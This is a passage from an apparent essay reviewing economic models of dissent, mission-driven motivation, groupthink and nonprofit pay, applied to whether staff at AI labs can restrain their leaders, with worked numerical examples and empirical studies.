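Disagreement also affects how much the staff believe the leader. An order is informative only if she would have given a different one on different evidence. An implementer who knows that she always orders her favorite project has no reason to think it is more than 50% likely to be right. In the example with 60% evidence, the chance that he works on a project he likes falls from 0.6 to 0.5. If he knows that she would not have ordered a project on preference alone, because she would have expected half-hearted work, he can take the order as a sign that the project is sound, and he works harder.

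A leader who follows the evidence will half the time order a project the implementer dislikes, which lowers the implementer's enthusiasm. This never happens if everyone has the same favorite project and the leader always orders it.

When the evidence is right 60% of the time, an organization that follows it has a 27% chance of success, compared with 25% for a wholly like-minded organization whose leader always orders her favorite project. The first organization picks the right project 60% of the time instead of 50%, which multiplies the chance of success by 1.2. Greater trust in orders multiplies it by another 1.2, and lower enthusiasm multiplies it by 0.75.

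| How often the evidence is right | Highest congruence at which the leader always follows it | Chance of success at or below that congruence | Chance of success with wholly like-minded staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.27 | 23% | 25% |
| 60% | 0.42 | 27% | 25% |
| 70% | 0.75 | 37% | 25% |
| 80% | 1 | 48% | 48% |

The like-minded organization does better when the evidence is poor, here meaning right less than about 58% of the time. A leader who knows little more than her staff loses little by ignoring what she knows, so everyone may as well work on something they like. When the evidence is very good, the leader follows it whoever works for her, so disagreement doesn't change the chance of success. Disagreement is most valuable in between, when the evidence is good enough to matter but a biased leader with like-minded staff would still ignore it.

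Too much opposition can also distort decisions. If the evidence is right only 52% of the time and the staff are certain to prefer a different project from the leader, she will order their favorite even when the evidence supports her own. She is pandering to them, and the evidence goes unused, as it does in the like-minded organization.

This form of restraint differs slightly from holding a leader to the mission. Staff who prefer the original plan make it harder for the leader to abandon it on a whim, but they don't stop her from doing so for good reasons. In the example, a leader with strong evidence that a new plan is better will adopt it even if everyone dislikes it.

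### What weakens the check

When Landier and colleagues added a success bonus for the implementer to their model, they found that a large enough bonus could stop the leader from following her evidence. An implementer who stands to earn a lot from any success will work on almost any project, so the leader no longer has to consider his preferences. With 60% evidence, a bonus of 0.5 lowers the congruence limit from 0.42 to 0.37. With a bonus above 1, no amount of disagreement will make her follow unwelcome evidence reliably. The opinions of an AI lab's staff may therefore restrain its leaders less if the staff stand to make large sums whenever the company does well.

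This is the reverse of Van den Steen's result, in which a bonus makes workers more likely to disobey. The results differ because Landier's implementer dislikes the project but accepts that it may well be the right one, so a bonus can overcome the dislike. Van den Steen's worker thinks the project is the wrong one, and a bonus for success gives that worker more reason to avoid it. Whether large equity stakes make lab staff more compliant may therefore depend on whether they dislike a decision or expect it to fail.

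Leaders may also prefer to avoid the check. With 60% evidence, the leader in the example gets a payoff of 0.25 from wholly like-minded staff and at most 0.21 from staff divided enough to make her follow the evidence, so she prefers the like-minded staff. An owner who cared only about success would choose the divided staff. With 70% evidence the leader would too, because being believed is worth more to her than having her own way. Landier and colleagues recommend that company boards help to choose senior executives and protect some of them, such as the finance chief, from dismissal by the chief executive. They quote Jean-Marie Messier, who ran the media conglomerate Vivendi until he was forced out over its expensive acquisitions. In a 1999 book, Messier wrote that he wanted executives who stood up for their convictions, and a few paragraphs later that he had hired all but two of them himself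 after checking that they shared his vision and values.

The model also has implications for who should lead. In one version, the established course is more likely to be right than a change. If it is almost certain to be right, the best organization consists entirely of people who favor it. If there is more doubt, the organization does best with a leader who favors change and staff who don't, and Landier and colleagues suggest recruiting such a leader from outside. The staff's reluctance stops the leader from making changes without good evidence, and the leader's preference for change ensures that good evidence is acted on. Landier and colleagues see a similar arrangement in governments where elected politicians want reform and a permanent civil service resists it. They think a neutral civil service is most useful when politicians know things that officials don't, such as whether the public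 will accept a reform, and that it is better to appoint officials who share the politicians' aims when politicians know no more than officials do.

These results depend on the leader committing to a project before she learns the implementer's preference. Landier and colleagues acknowledge that dissent would sometimes lose its value if he could tell her in advance. Dissent would also be unnecessary if a contract could pay the leader extra for succeeding with the project she likes less. Staff at an AI lab can usually make their views known before a decision, so the assumption that the leader doesn't know their preferences fits labs less well than large bureaucracies.

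### Executives who were there before the chief executive

*Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues, 2013) looked for signs of this check in large American companies. It counted top executives as "independent" if they had joined the firm before its current chief executive took the job, assuming that later arrivals would tend to share the chief executive's preferences or feel they owed the chief executive something. It found that firms with a smaller share of independent executives were less profitable, and that their shareholders did worse after large acquisitions. Both findings held after accounting for the board of directors' independence.

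The effect is modest. In an early draft marked very preliminary, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2005) estimated it at about one percentage point of return on assets for a typical difference between firms (one standard deviation in the measure). They called this "not very large" but more consistent than the effects of the usual measures of corporate governance. Board independence had no clear relationship with profitability in their data.

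Landier and colleagues say in the theoretical paper that these results "are not a test" of their model, because other explanations are possible. Long-serving executives may be more willing to warn the board or the press about misconduct, which would restrain a chief executive without anyone working less hard. Causation could also run the other way, since a new chief executive may bring in more new people when a firm is already in trouble. A later 2005 draft by Landier, Sraer and Thesmar tried to remove such effects by adjusting for the chief executive's time in the job, whether he or she came from outside, and how many executives arrived within a year of the appointment.

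The measure is rough. It counts anyone who joined the company long ago as independent, even if the current chief executive promoted them to the top. The later draft covers 11,179 annual observations of firms from 1992 to 2002, but for 4,307 of them the measure depends on a single executive, because companies often did not report when the others had joined. Such errors would normally make a real effect look smaller than it is.

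Landier and colleagues think these executives restrain the chief executive through covert resistance rather than open conflict. An executive's work is hard to monitor, so someone who is unconvinced by a strategy can shirk, alter it slightly or even lie about whether it is feasible. Landier and colleagues also accept that a skeptical team, though it probably makes fewer mistakes, is less likely to commit fully to any one direction.

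The study provides little evidence about missions, because its subjects were highly paid executives of ordinary companies, who may have resisted bad acquisitions to protect their own jobs or shares. But it suggests that people who joined under earlier leaders can restrain a new one. At a lab, the equivalent would be staff who joined before a change of leadership or strategy.

### Staff who gather the evidence

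In Landier's model, the leader receives the evidence without anyone having to search for it. In many organizations the staff have to find it, and those who do the work often know best where to look. *Information Acquisition, Decision Making, and Implementation in Organizations* (Itoh and Morita, 2023) models this with one person who first looks for evidence and then carries out whichever project the leader chooses.

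In a 2015 version, Itoh and Morita illustrate the idea with the making of *The Godfather*. The director, Francis Ford Coppola, wanted Marlon Brando and the then unknown Al Pacino in the main roles, but the executives at Paramount wanted neither. Coppola shot screen tests to change their minds and eventually got both actors. If he had agreed with the studio, he would have had little reason to make the tests. The executives had reason to listen because they needed him to direct the film with enthusiasm.

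An implementer who disagrees with the leader gains more from finding evidence, because without it the leader orders her own favorite. Suppose the benefits and effort costs are the same as in the earlier example, and any evidence the implementer finds is right 80% of the time and visible to both of them. If he finds evidence, the job is worth 0.2 to him, after subtracting the expected cost of effort, whether or not he shares the leader's taste. With no evidence, it is worth 0.125 to him if he likes her favorite but only about 0.03 if he doesn't. Finding evidence therefore gains the like-minded implementer 0.075 and the dissenter about 0.17. If the cost of searching rises with the square of the effort, the dissenter searches more than twice as hard as the like-minded one.

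Whether this helps depends on how hard it is to search for evidence. If searching is easy enough that the like-minded implementer finds evidence 30% of the time and the dissenter about 68% of the time, the project succeeds about 32% of the time with the like-minded implementer and 36% with the dissenter. If searching is twice as hard, both find evidence half as often, and the project succeeds 28% of the time with the like-minded implementer and 24% with the dissenter, because the dissenter too often works without enthusiasm on a project that nobody has investigated.

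The leader also has to see the evidence. If only the implementer sees it and can misreport it, a dissenter will be tempted to claim that it supports his own favorite, so the leader can't fully trust his report. Itoh and Morita found that the extra incentive to avoid ignorance then disappears. They concluded that conflict helps only if the evidence is precise enough and the manager is balanced and willing to respond to feedback. Safety researchers who disagree with a lab's leaders may therefore do more careful research, but only if the leaders can check the findings and would act on them.

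### Advisers with a different opinion

An adviser who doesn't carry out the decision can be useful in much the same way. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who has exactly the same goal as the leader but starts with a different opinion about the facts. Looking for evidence takes effort on the adviser's part, and the adviser can hide any evidence found but cannot fake it.

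Suppose a company must decide how long to test a product, and testing too long is as bad as testing too briefly. The leader thinks 20 weeks is right, the adviser thinks 30, and both would give a new study the same weight as their existing opinion. The adviser expects the study to point to 30 weeks, which would move the leader to 25. An adviser who agreed with the leader would still value a better-informed decision, but wouldn't expect the study to move the decision in any particular direction. The adviser who disagrees has an extra reason to do the study, which Che and Kartik call the persuasion motive.

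The drawback is that the adviser may hide unwelcome results. If the study points to 16 weeks, the leader would cut the test from 20 weeks to 18. The adviser, who now thinks 23 weeks is right, would rather keep quiet and leave it at 20. But a leader who understands this will suspect that a silent adviser has found something inconvenient, and will test for less than 20 weeks. An adviser who has found nothing faces the same suspicion and can't disprove it. Avoiding this effect, which Che and Kartik call prejudice, gives the adviser a second reason to look for evidence.

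Che and Kartik found that a leader with a wide choice of advisers should always pick one who disagrees at least a little about what will work. When the disagreement is small, the adviser hides almost nothing, but the wish to persuade the leader is already strong enough to make the adviser work harder to find evidence. The same isn't true of an adviser who agrees about the facts but wants a different outcome, because that adviser doesn't expect the evidence to help. So a leader gains more reliably from a slight difference over what will work than from a slight difference over goals. The most diligent adviser has a different goal and also expects the evidence to support it. Che and Kartik call this adviser a zealot, and zealots also have reason to hide evidence that doesn't support their goal.

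These models differ on whether to let dissenters decide. In Che and Kartik's model, an adviser who makes the decision no longer has to persuade anyone, and so does less research. Landier and colleagues also found that evidence is less likely to be used when the implementer chooses, because he may simply do what he likes. But Van den Steen found that people work harder on their own plans, and Itoh and Morita (2024), in *Delegation and Decision Process in Organizations*, found conditions in which a leader does best to give a dissenting agent complete control over which project to choose. Much seems to depend on whether an organization has a greater need for good evidence or for effort.

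### What perfect matching removes

Besley and Ghatak's matching model doesn't include private evidence that a leader might ignore. When such evidence exists, perfect matching has a drawback. If everyone also favors the same projects, congruence is 1, and no employee is reluctant in a way that would make the leader reconsider. In the example with 70% evidence, the chance of success is then 25%, compared with 37% for a more divided staff.

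But people who share a mission may favor different projects. A lab could recruit only people who want AI to benefit humanity and still employ some who would release a model early and others who would hold it back. It would then have much of the motivation that matching provides and keep the disagreement that makes leaders consider evidence. It would lose that disagreement if it also selected for agreement with its current strategy, which may be hard to avoid when interviewers take agreement as a sign of commitment.

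Staff whose preferences closely match their leaders' can also become a check on them later. Staff who joined because they liked the original plan give leaders little trouble while the leaders still like it too. If the leaders' preferences change and the staff's don't, congruence falls, and the staff become reluctant to work on the new plan. Like the executives who were there before the chief executive, they then restrain the leaders until the leaders replace or persuade them.

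## 2000 to 2013: models in which committed staff are easier to lead

Staff who disagree with a leader restrain her only if they are willing to act, and committed staff may have reasons not to disagree or not to act. They may think quitting would hurt the mission, they may have agreed with the leader before they joined, their employer may have influenced what they care about, or they may avoid bad news about a project they depend on. Economists have modeled all four possibilities, often to explain something else, such as flat pay or high morale, so some of what follows about how easily staff can be led is inference.

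### Staff who still care after they leave

*Pro-social Motivation and the Delivery of Social Services* (Francois and Vlassopoulos, 2008) distinguishes two ways people can care about a project. Output-oriented altruists value the outcome, whoever brings it about. Action-oriented altruists value their own part in the work and lose that value when they leave. In Besley and Ghatak's 2005 model, workers are action-oriented, which makes it easier for them to walk away from a mission that has gone wrong.

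In the example of two lab employees who each gave up $40,000 a year, the less committed one valued the mission at $40,000 and quit when a decision destroyed a quarter of that value. Quitting makes sense if the value came from taking part. But suppose the employee cares about the outcome, and values the improvement their work makes to it at $40,000. The decision makes the outcome worse whether or not the employee stays. If their work is still as useful as before, staying is still worth $40,000, so the employee has no new reason to leave.

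Workers who care about the outcome also find it harder to withhold effort. Francois (2000), in *'Public service motivation' as an argument for government provision*, set out conditions under which a government agency gets more effort from such workers than a private firm would. Suppose a nurse could save effort worth $3,000 by doing the job badly, and the harm to patients would upset the nurse as much as losing $5,000. In a public hospital whose managers gain nothing by repairing the harm, the nurse works hard without a bonus. A private owner would lose money if care got worse, and so would step in. If the owner repaired four-fifths of the harm, the rest would upset the nurse only as much as losing $1,000, and the owner would have to offer at least $2,000 extra for good work.

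In a later paper on nonprofits, *Not-for-profit Provision of Public Services*, Francois made the general point that concern for a service motivates staff only if they believe their effort affects what people finally receive. So staff may work hardest for managers who would let the service suffer. These staff can't easily protest by slowing down, because that would hurt the people they want to help. The 2000 model is less informative about resignations, because in it pay more than makes up for the effort.

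Besley and Ghatak's 2001 model is about who should own a project, such as a school, when two parties both value it but can't write a contract to settle every later dispute. Ghatak explains that, unlike the standard theory of ownership, the model allows for a partner who still cares about the project after leaving.

Suppose a charity and a government build a school together. The school is worth 100 to the charity and 40 to the government, but it would be worth only 60% as much to each if either pulled out. The charity would then lose 40 and the government 16. If they split the gain from cooperating equally, each ends up 28 better off than if cooperation had broken down. The charity ends up with 88, having given up 12 in money or concessions to keep the government involved. An employee who cares about a lab's mission more than its leaders do is in the charity's position, and has less bargaining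 power than one whose leaders care more.

A single resignation involves a similar calculation. Suppose an employee's departure would cut the chance of a good outcome by 5 percentage points, and a disputed decision would cut it by 10. Resigning in protest loses 5 points for certain and recovers 10 if the leaders reverse the decision, so it makes sense only if the chance of a reversal is more than 50%. Pay can shift this threshold. If a good outcome is worth $1 million to the employee, each point is worth $10,000. An offer elsewhere that pays $20,000 more lowers the threshold to 30%, and one that pays $20,000 less raises it to 70%.

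Threatening to resign would require less sacrifice, because an employee whose threat works never has to leave. But the leaders may not believe the threat. Once they have refused for good, leaving can't change their decision and would only cut the chance of a good outcome by another 5 points. Leaders who know how much the employee cares about the outcome can therefore expect the employee to stay.

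The 5 points depend on who would take over the job. Francois's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a university department that needs a head. Most academics would rather do research and let a colleague run it. If a contract could guarantee good work from whoever took the job, even the academics who cared about the department would leave it to someone else. Because no contract can, they worry that someone will take the job for selfish reasons, and one of them may reluctantly volunteer. Raising the salary can backfire by attracting more of the selfish candidates.

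An employee who expects to be replaced by someone less careful has the same reason to stay at a lab after a decision they oppose. If the replacement would be just as good, leaving wouldn't hurt the mission, but it wouldn't hurt the leaders much either.

The calculation changes if leaving does some good. The employee might do equally useful work for a rival with the same mission, alert outsiders to a problem, or make the leaders more cautious next time. Several people who resign together may also have a much better chance than one person of reversing the decision. An employee who concludes that the lab is making a bad outcome more likely has no reason to stay and help the lab, unless they can change it from inside.

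It is also unclear how many people care mainly about outcomes. *Disentangling the Sources of Pro-social Behavior in the Workplace* (2009) describes a field experiment in which students doing data entry worked harder when the task gave them a chance to contribute to a good cause, but concern about the final result did not increase their effort further. If lab staff were like these students, they would find it easier to leave. But data entry gives people little reason to think that the result depends on them, and some lab staff may have good reason to think so.

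If staff stay because they care about the outcome, those who oppose a decision will say so, then stay and work just as hard without a raise. They have no reason to pretend to agree. Protest resignations should be most common while leaders could still change their minds, and others when a rival with a similar mission is hiring.

### Leaders whose vision attracts people who agree

Staff may also go along with a leader because they chose her for her views. *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision* (Van den Steen, 2005) defines vision as a strong belief about the right course of action, and shows that a manager with such a belief attracts employees with similar beliefs.

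Suppose two workers are like the matched one in Besley and Ghatak's model, to whom success is worth 0.45 in bonus and motivation combined. The first thinks project A has a 70% chance of success and project B 40%, and the second thinks the reverse. Ignore the cost of effort, and suppose both could get 0.22 elsewhere. If the leader is equally likely to choose either project, each worker expects a 55% chance of success, which is worth about 0.25, so both are willing to join. If everyone knows that the leader will choose A, the job is worth 0.315 to the first worker and only 0.18 to the second, so only the first joins, and the leader gets staff who already support project A without having to persuade anyone.

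Van den Steen's related paper, *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)*, argues that people whose success depends on good decisions prefer colleagues who share their beliefs, because they expect those colleagues to make the right choices. It also finds that a firm may benefit from hiring a manager with strong beliefs, since shared beliefs give the firm direction.

A leader's vision can influence even staff who don't share it. Rotemberg and Saloner (2000), in *Visionaries, Managers, and Strategic Direction*, modeled companies that can reward employees for new ideas only when they use them. Suppose developing an idea takes $20,000 worth of effort, and the employee receives $50,000 if the company uses it. If an impartial chief executive would use it 30% of the time, the expected reward is $15,000 and the employee doesn't develop it. If the chief executive's bias toward that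 kind of project raises the chance to 60%, the expected reward is $30,000 and the employee goes ahead. The same bias gives employees less reason to develop ideas that don't fit the vision.

The leader then sees many proposals for the course she already prefers and few for any other. Rotemberg and Saloner found that profits may be higher still if impartial managers decide which projects to investigate, even though those managers will sometimes depart from the chief executive's strategy.

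Employers may want bias in their staff too. In a 2007 model of bureaucrats, the economist Canice Prendergast assumed that officials work hard because they care about the job, and concluded that agencies should hire biased ones. Some agencies do best with officials who care about their clients more than the agency does, and others with officials who are tougher on clients. But agencies can't rely on self-selection, because the jobs may attract both the people they most want and those they least want.

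*The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) applies a similar idea to companies. In its model, a mission-focused firm pursues its mission by hiring a manager biased toward that mission, then uses strong financial incentives to counteract the bias. If this model is right, a lab could pay its managers large bonuses because they are highly motivated, which complicates Besley and Ghatak's view that heavy bonuses may be a symptom of weak motivation.

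Sorting makes staff easy to lead only in the direction they already favored. Those who joined because they liked project A may resist if the leader switches to B, so a strong vision can restrict her later choices. Their support for A also doesn't show that they would abandon the mission as they understood it when they joined, since A may have been part of that understanding. Sorting is more dangerous if the leader's plan served the mission poorly from the start, because the people most likely to object never applied.

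An outsider could detect sorting by comparing the views of people who accepted a lab's job offers with those of people who turned them down. If sorting is occurring, the two groups should disagree before anyone starts work, and new staff should agree with the leaders about as much as long-serving staff do. A change of leader should change who applies. If the leader stays but reverses course, objections and departures should rise.

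### Employers that influence what staff care about

In the models so far, staff arrive with their motivation already formed. George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton proposed in 2005 that firms can invest in changing it. In their model, insiders identify with the firm and feel bad about doing less than the job requires, while outsiders feel bad about doing more than the minimum.

Suppose hard work costs $10,000 in effort, and acting against one's identity feels as bad as losing $5,000. An outsider will work hard only if doing so pays at least $15,000 more than slacking, while $5,000 is enough for an insider. The firm therefore has a reason to spend money on turning outsiders into insiders, through training, ceremonies or anything else that works. (Later models examine how new staff take on an organization's values over time.)

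In *Stories at Work*, Akerlof, Matouschek and Rayo model a firm that chooses the story it tells employees about their work. They treat the story as a kind of advertising that changes what employees value. The firm is a team that shares its output equally. It can also reward individual performance, but its measure of performance captures an employee's own output better than it captures quality or help given to colleagues.

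The cheapest way to get ideal effort is always one of two designs. A "purpose-driven" organization pays no individual bonuses and tells a story about the importance of the team's output. An "incentive-driven" one pays large bonuses and tells a narrower story about standards, such as quality or helping others, to stop the bonuses from distorting the work.

Suppose the team has ten members, so each gets only a tenth of the value of any extra output. At the ideal level of effort, a member needs an incentive of 1 to add another unit of effort. The member's share of the output provides 0.1, so the firm must supply the other 0.9. A purpose story has to supply all of it. If the firm pays bonuses, it needs a story only for what its measure misses. If the measure responds to helping colleagues a quarter as strongly as to an employee's own output, this narrower story has to supply three-quarters of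 0.9, or 0.675. The firm will therefore choose the purpose story only if each unit of motivation costs less than three-quarters as much to create with it as with the narrower story. The purpose story costs less to tell when employees naturally value what the firm produces, so a firm with a popular mission is more likely to choose it.

Akerlof and colleagues use the Mayo Clinic as an example. It pays doctors according to specialty and length of service, hires mostly from its own medical school and emphasizes that the patient comes first. To show how easily such a message spreads, they retell an anecdote about a custodian who, when asked why she was cleaning a room so hard, said she was saving patients' lives.

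Leaders who can choose the story that motivates staff may also be able to rewrite it when they want to change the project. In Besley and Ghatak's model, changing the project raised the employer's payoff from 0.2025 to 0.25 if the matched worker stayed equally keen. The employer would therefore pay up to 0.0475, or $19,000 in the units of that example, for a new story that fully restored the worker's motivation. If such a story cost less than that, the worker's original preference for the old project would no longer stop the employer from changing it.

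Akerlof and colleagues don't consider whether this would work. The firm in their model chooses its story once, so the model can't show whether employees who have accepted one story would accept another that contradicts it. They do acknowledge that employees are more receptive to some stories than others, especially ones that fit their self-image.

An established story can also constrain leaders. The US Marine Corps teaches that "every Marine is a rifleman" and puts recruits through a grueling boot camp. When it had trouble filling cybersecurity jobs, it considered letting civilian experts join at a middle rank without boot camp. It was reluctant because the exception might have made the story harder to believe.

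The content of the story may matter too. Akerlof and colleagues describe how Marvin Bower, the former head of the consulting firm McKinsey, told its partners not to do anything that was good for business if they had any doubt that it was professional. Staff can apply a rule like that to a particular decision more easily than a broad purpose such as benefiting humanity, so a story about standards may make it easier for them to object.

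If an employer is changing what staff care about, their views should shift after they join rather than before. The clearest sign would be staff describing the mission differently soon after leaders do, without new evidence that also convinced outsiders. An outsider would need a record of what staff had earlier regarded as a breach, because people may misremember their past views.

### Staff who avoid bad news

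Staff who keep their original values may still go along with a leader because they avoid evidence that the project is going wrong. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models a team whose members all receive the same bad news. Each can accept it and stop work, or explain it away and carry on. Those who carry on waste their effort but can feel hopeful until the results arrive.

Suppose the project starts with an 80% chance of being sound. If everyone works on it, each member gains 2 if it is sound and loses 2 if it is flawed. A quarter of that gain or loss comes from the member's own work and the rest from everyone else's. The effort of working counts as a loss of 0.2 for each member, and hope or dread about the result counts for 30% as much as the result itself. The team then learns that the project is flawed.

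| What the others do | Payoff from accepting the news | Payoff from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the news and stop | 0 | −0.10 |
| Ignore the news and carry on | −1.95 | −1.84 |

If the others stop, a member who ignores the news loses 0.2 to effort and 0.5 through their own misguided work, and gains 0.6 from false hope. The total is −0.1, so accepting the news is better. If the others carry on, a realist loses 1.5 from the others' work and another 0.45 from dreading it, a total of −1.95. A member who joins them in ignoring the news loses 0.2 to effort and 2 from the whole group's work, but gains 0.36 from false hope. (The false hope is weaker here because people who habitually ignore bad news know they can't fully trust their own optimism, and fall back on the original 80%.) The total is −1.84, which is slightly better than being the only realist.

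A team can therefore remain either realistic or in denial. Everyone would be much better off if the whole team accepted the news, but nobody gains by accepting it alone.

Denial spreads when other people's mistaken optimism does harm, because the harm makes the truth more painful to face. Let p be the original chance that the project is sound, g the gain if it is, d the damage if it isn't, and k the share of each person's result that depends on colleagues. The same team can settle into either realism or denial, for some strength of hope and dread, if

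(1 − p)(g + d) < k × d.

The left side of the condition reflects the appeal of wishful thinking when colleagues' behavior makes no difference. The right side is the damage that colleagues' denial does to each person, and it must be larger for the condition to hold. In the example, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 1.5. There k is 0.75, and the condition would fail if k were below 0.4.

The condition also fails if carrying on with a flawed project still benefits everyone. Suppose each member gains 0.4 instead of losing 2 when everyone carries on. A realist then gains 0.3 from the others' work, so their optimism makes the bad news easier for the realist to accept. Denial by some members therefore tends to discourage denial in the rest. Bénabou calls such shared optimism "group morale" when it leads people to do useful work they would otherwise have left to others, as in team sports.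 He suggests that the same can-do attitude may help a young company but endanger it later, once it takes bigger risks.

Committed staff may be especially prone to harmful denial, because strong concern for colleagues or the group has the same effect in the model as a financial stake. Bénabou also expects denial to be more common in ventures with new and complex technology, a good chance of profit and a small chance of disaster, and among people who can't easily leave. AI labs' technology fits this description well. Many of their staff could find other jobs, which should make it easier to admit that the company is in trouble. But a new job wouldn't protect them from a disaster that affected everyone, and in Bénabou's account people may deny global problems such as climate change because they can't escape them.

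A manager's mistakes can cause workers to lose their jobs, while a worker who is too optimistic does the manager little harm. Bénabou found that workers in such an organization tend to adopt the manager's realism or denial, and that they influence the manager's outlook much less. They can come to put too much faith in a leader's vision without any pressure from her.

Sufficiently bad news can end the denial. If the damage in the example rises from 2 to 3.5, accepting the news becomes the better choice even when everyone else ignores it. But where people's outcomes depend more on one another, worse news can push a realistic group into denial. Organizations can protect themselves by setting up safeguards for dissenters and whistleblowers in advance, since people in denial will not want to hear from them later.

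Bénabou acknowledged that no formal study had yet tested the idea on whole firms or markets, and relied largely on case studies and official investigations. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock. They could have sold at almost any time, but most never did. He also cited research on managers who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They were more likely than property lawyers, or financial analysts who covered other industries, to buy a house at the peak of the market. These people seem to have believed what they were saying, but that doesn't prove they were avoiding bad news. Optimists may have been more likely to take those jobs, as in Van den Steen's model.

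Denial can look like fear, since frightened employees also keep quiet. Bénabou suggests looking at what people do when nobody is monitoring them. Frightened employees should act on their doubts in private, for example by selling their shares, while people in denial should act as optimistically as they talk. Leaders in denial will also ignore confidential and credible warnings, as Enron's chief executive did with a memo from an Enron vice president. At an AI lab, share sales would reveal less about what employees believe about safety, because they could think the work was dangerous and still expect the company to make a lot of money. A better test would be whether the staff with the most at stake are more optimistic about safety than outside experts who have seen the same evidence, and whether the gap widens after bad news.

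## Evidence on pay, from the 1980s to the 2020s

In the models, an employer can pay less if its workers share its mission. The evidence suggests many people accept lower pay for a mission, but how much lower varies widely. Workers in Florida who moved from ordinary firms to nonprofits took a pay cut of only about 1% on average, though those who moved into legal aid took a cut of 13% or more. Swedish men in the most environmentally sustainable industries earn 5% to 10% less than similar men elsewhere. In one experiment, online workers asked for 44% less pay after learning about the employer's social responsibility. These studies compare different things, and a small pay gap doesn't prove that staff are unmotivated.

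### Why the early comparisons disagreed

In 1989, the economist Anne Preston found that nonprofit managers and professionals earned 18% less per hour than similar people in for-profit firms. Ruhm and Borkoski (2000), in *Compensation in the Nonprofit Sector*, explain that early researchers like Preston had to guess who worked for a nonprofit, because their data didn't record it. The 1990 census did, and Leete (2001), in *Whither the Nonprofit Wage Differential?*, used its records on 4.1 million private-sector employees and found either no overall gap or a slight nonprofit advantage.

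Much of the disagreement comes from how each study treats industry. Ruhm and Borkoski used national survey data from 1994 to 1998 on Americans aged 25 to 55. Nonprofit workers earned 11% less per week than for-profit workers of similar age, education and background. But more than half of the nonprofit workers were in hospitals, social services or religious organizations, and nonprofit jobs were more common in low-paying industries. When Ruhm and Borkoski accounted for seven industries, the gap almost disappeared. Accounting for occupation instead widened it to 14%.

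It is not obvious which comparison is right. Suppose a social worker could earn $40,000 at either a nonprofit or a for-profit agency, and $50,000 in an office job that requires similar skills. A comparison within social services would find no sacrifice. But if the social worker wants to help families and could do so at either agency, the mission comes from the work rather than the employer, and the sacrifice is $10,000. A comparison across industries would find this sacrifice, but would also include any low pay that has other causes, such as tight public budgets.

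In some industries, nonprofits pay more than for-profits. Ruhm and Borkoski found that nonprofit hospital workers earned 3% to 7% more than their for-profit peers, and nonprofit social service workers 4% to 11% more. One explanation is that managers who can't keep the profits have less to gain from holding down wages. A nonprofit could then have highly motivated staff and still pay them well.

Unmeasured ability also makes the comparison harder. Weisbrod thought that public-interest lawyers had given up much higher earnings in private practice. But Ruhm and Borkoski report that the economist Goddeeris reanalyzed the same data in 1988 and attributed the pay gap to the lawyers' personal characteristics. Goddeeris concluded that they earned no less than they would have in private firms.

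In *Nonprofit earnings and sectoral employment in the United States since 1994* (2024), the Bureau of Labor Statistics used more recent survey data and found that nonprofit workers earned 5% to 13% more per hour than for-profit workers, partly because they were older and better educated. After it adjusted for these and other differences, including detailed occupation and broad industry, nonprofit workers earned 4% to 7% less.

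The Bureau also left out people who hadn't reported their earnings, who now make up about a third of workers in the survey. The Census Bureau fills in their earnings using those of similar people, but doesn't check whether those people also work for nonprofits. Including the filled-in earnings makes any nonprofit pay gap look smaller, and may have hidden part of it in earlier work with the same survey.

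### Following people who change jobs

Researchers can account for unmeasured ability by comparing the same person's pay in nonprofit and for-profit jobs. Ruhm and Borkoski found that people who left nonprofits for firms gained about 4%, while those who went the other way lost about 2%. However, people tend to move when they have a good offer. Someone who would have to take a 15% pay cut to join a nonprofit may stay put, so the 2% figure probably understates the usual loss.

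*Is Compassion a Good Career Move?* (Johnston and Johnston, 2020) uses far better data, the tax and earnings records of Florida's whole workforce from 2003 to 2012. It studies people who spent at least a year and a half in each job, whose moves include 92,429 from firms to nonprofits and 66,928 the other way. It compares these with about 1.6 million moves within the same sector, to separate the effect of joining a nonprofit from the effect of changing jobs.

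Nonprofit workers earned 5.5% less than for-profit workers on average, but about 80% of this gap reflected differences between the workers themselves, since those who worked for nonprofits also tended to earn less when they worked for firms. For someone earning $60,000 at a firm, the full gap is $3,300 a year, while the loss from moving to a nonprofit is about $600. Ghatak cites this study as evidence that workers accept wage cuts to join mission-driven organizations. It supports that claim, but the average cut is very small.

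The average hides large differences between industries:

| Type of work | Change in pay at a nonprofit |
|---|---|
| Legal aid | −13% |
| Religious organizations | −10% |
| Insurance | −4% |
| Banking (credit unions) | −3% |
| Hospitals and nursing homes | about 0 |
| Family services | +3% |
| Outpatient healthcare | +4% |
| Childcare | +5% |

The biggest pay losses are in organizations with an obvious mission, as the models predict. But Johnston and Johnston found no evidence that the differences between industries were related to how much people benefited from nonprofit work in ways other than pay. In several kinds of charity, the loss shrank over time. They suggest that charities may pay new staff less while vetting or training them, which would make part of the loss temporary. A separate comparison of lawyers who left for-profit employers found that those who joined nonprofits earned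 17% less than those who joined other for-profit employers, which is closer to Weisbrod's conclusion than to Goddeeris's.

High earners also lost more. Workers at the 95th percentile lost 10%, while those in the bottom quarter gained. Perhaps well-paid people can better afford to support a cause, or value their influence over a nonprofit's direction. But American tax rules also discourage high nonprofit salaries. If the tax authorities decide a manager's pay is unreasonable, the manager has to return the excess and pay a 25% tax on it, and the board members who approved it pay a fine.

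Because studies of movers compare people with themselves, they control for any lasting preference for meaningful work along with any difference in ability. A doctor might take a low-paid job at a for-profit clinic in a poor neighborhood, then move to a nonprofit clinic at the same salary. The study would record no sacrifice, even if the doctor could have earned far more elsewhere throughout. Some of the 80% that Johnston and Johnston attribute to differences between people could therefore be due to motivation.

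Many employees also don't know they work for a nonprofit. According to the tax records, 72% of Florida's healthcare workers were at nonprofit hospitals, but in a household survey only 43% said they worked for one. People can't knowingly accept lower pay to work for a nonprofit if they don't know they work for one, though they may still care about their patients.

### Scientists who give up pay to publish

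Scientists in industry are the closest precedent for AI researchers who value the freedom to publish. Many companies let their scientists publish, while others keep results secret. In a 2004 study, the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers that each of a group of postdoctoral biologists had received from different employers. The more an employer let its researchers take part in open science, the lower the salary it offered. This result held when academic jobs were excluded, but it appeared only when comparing offers made to the same person.

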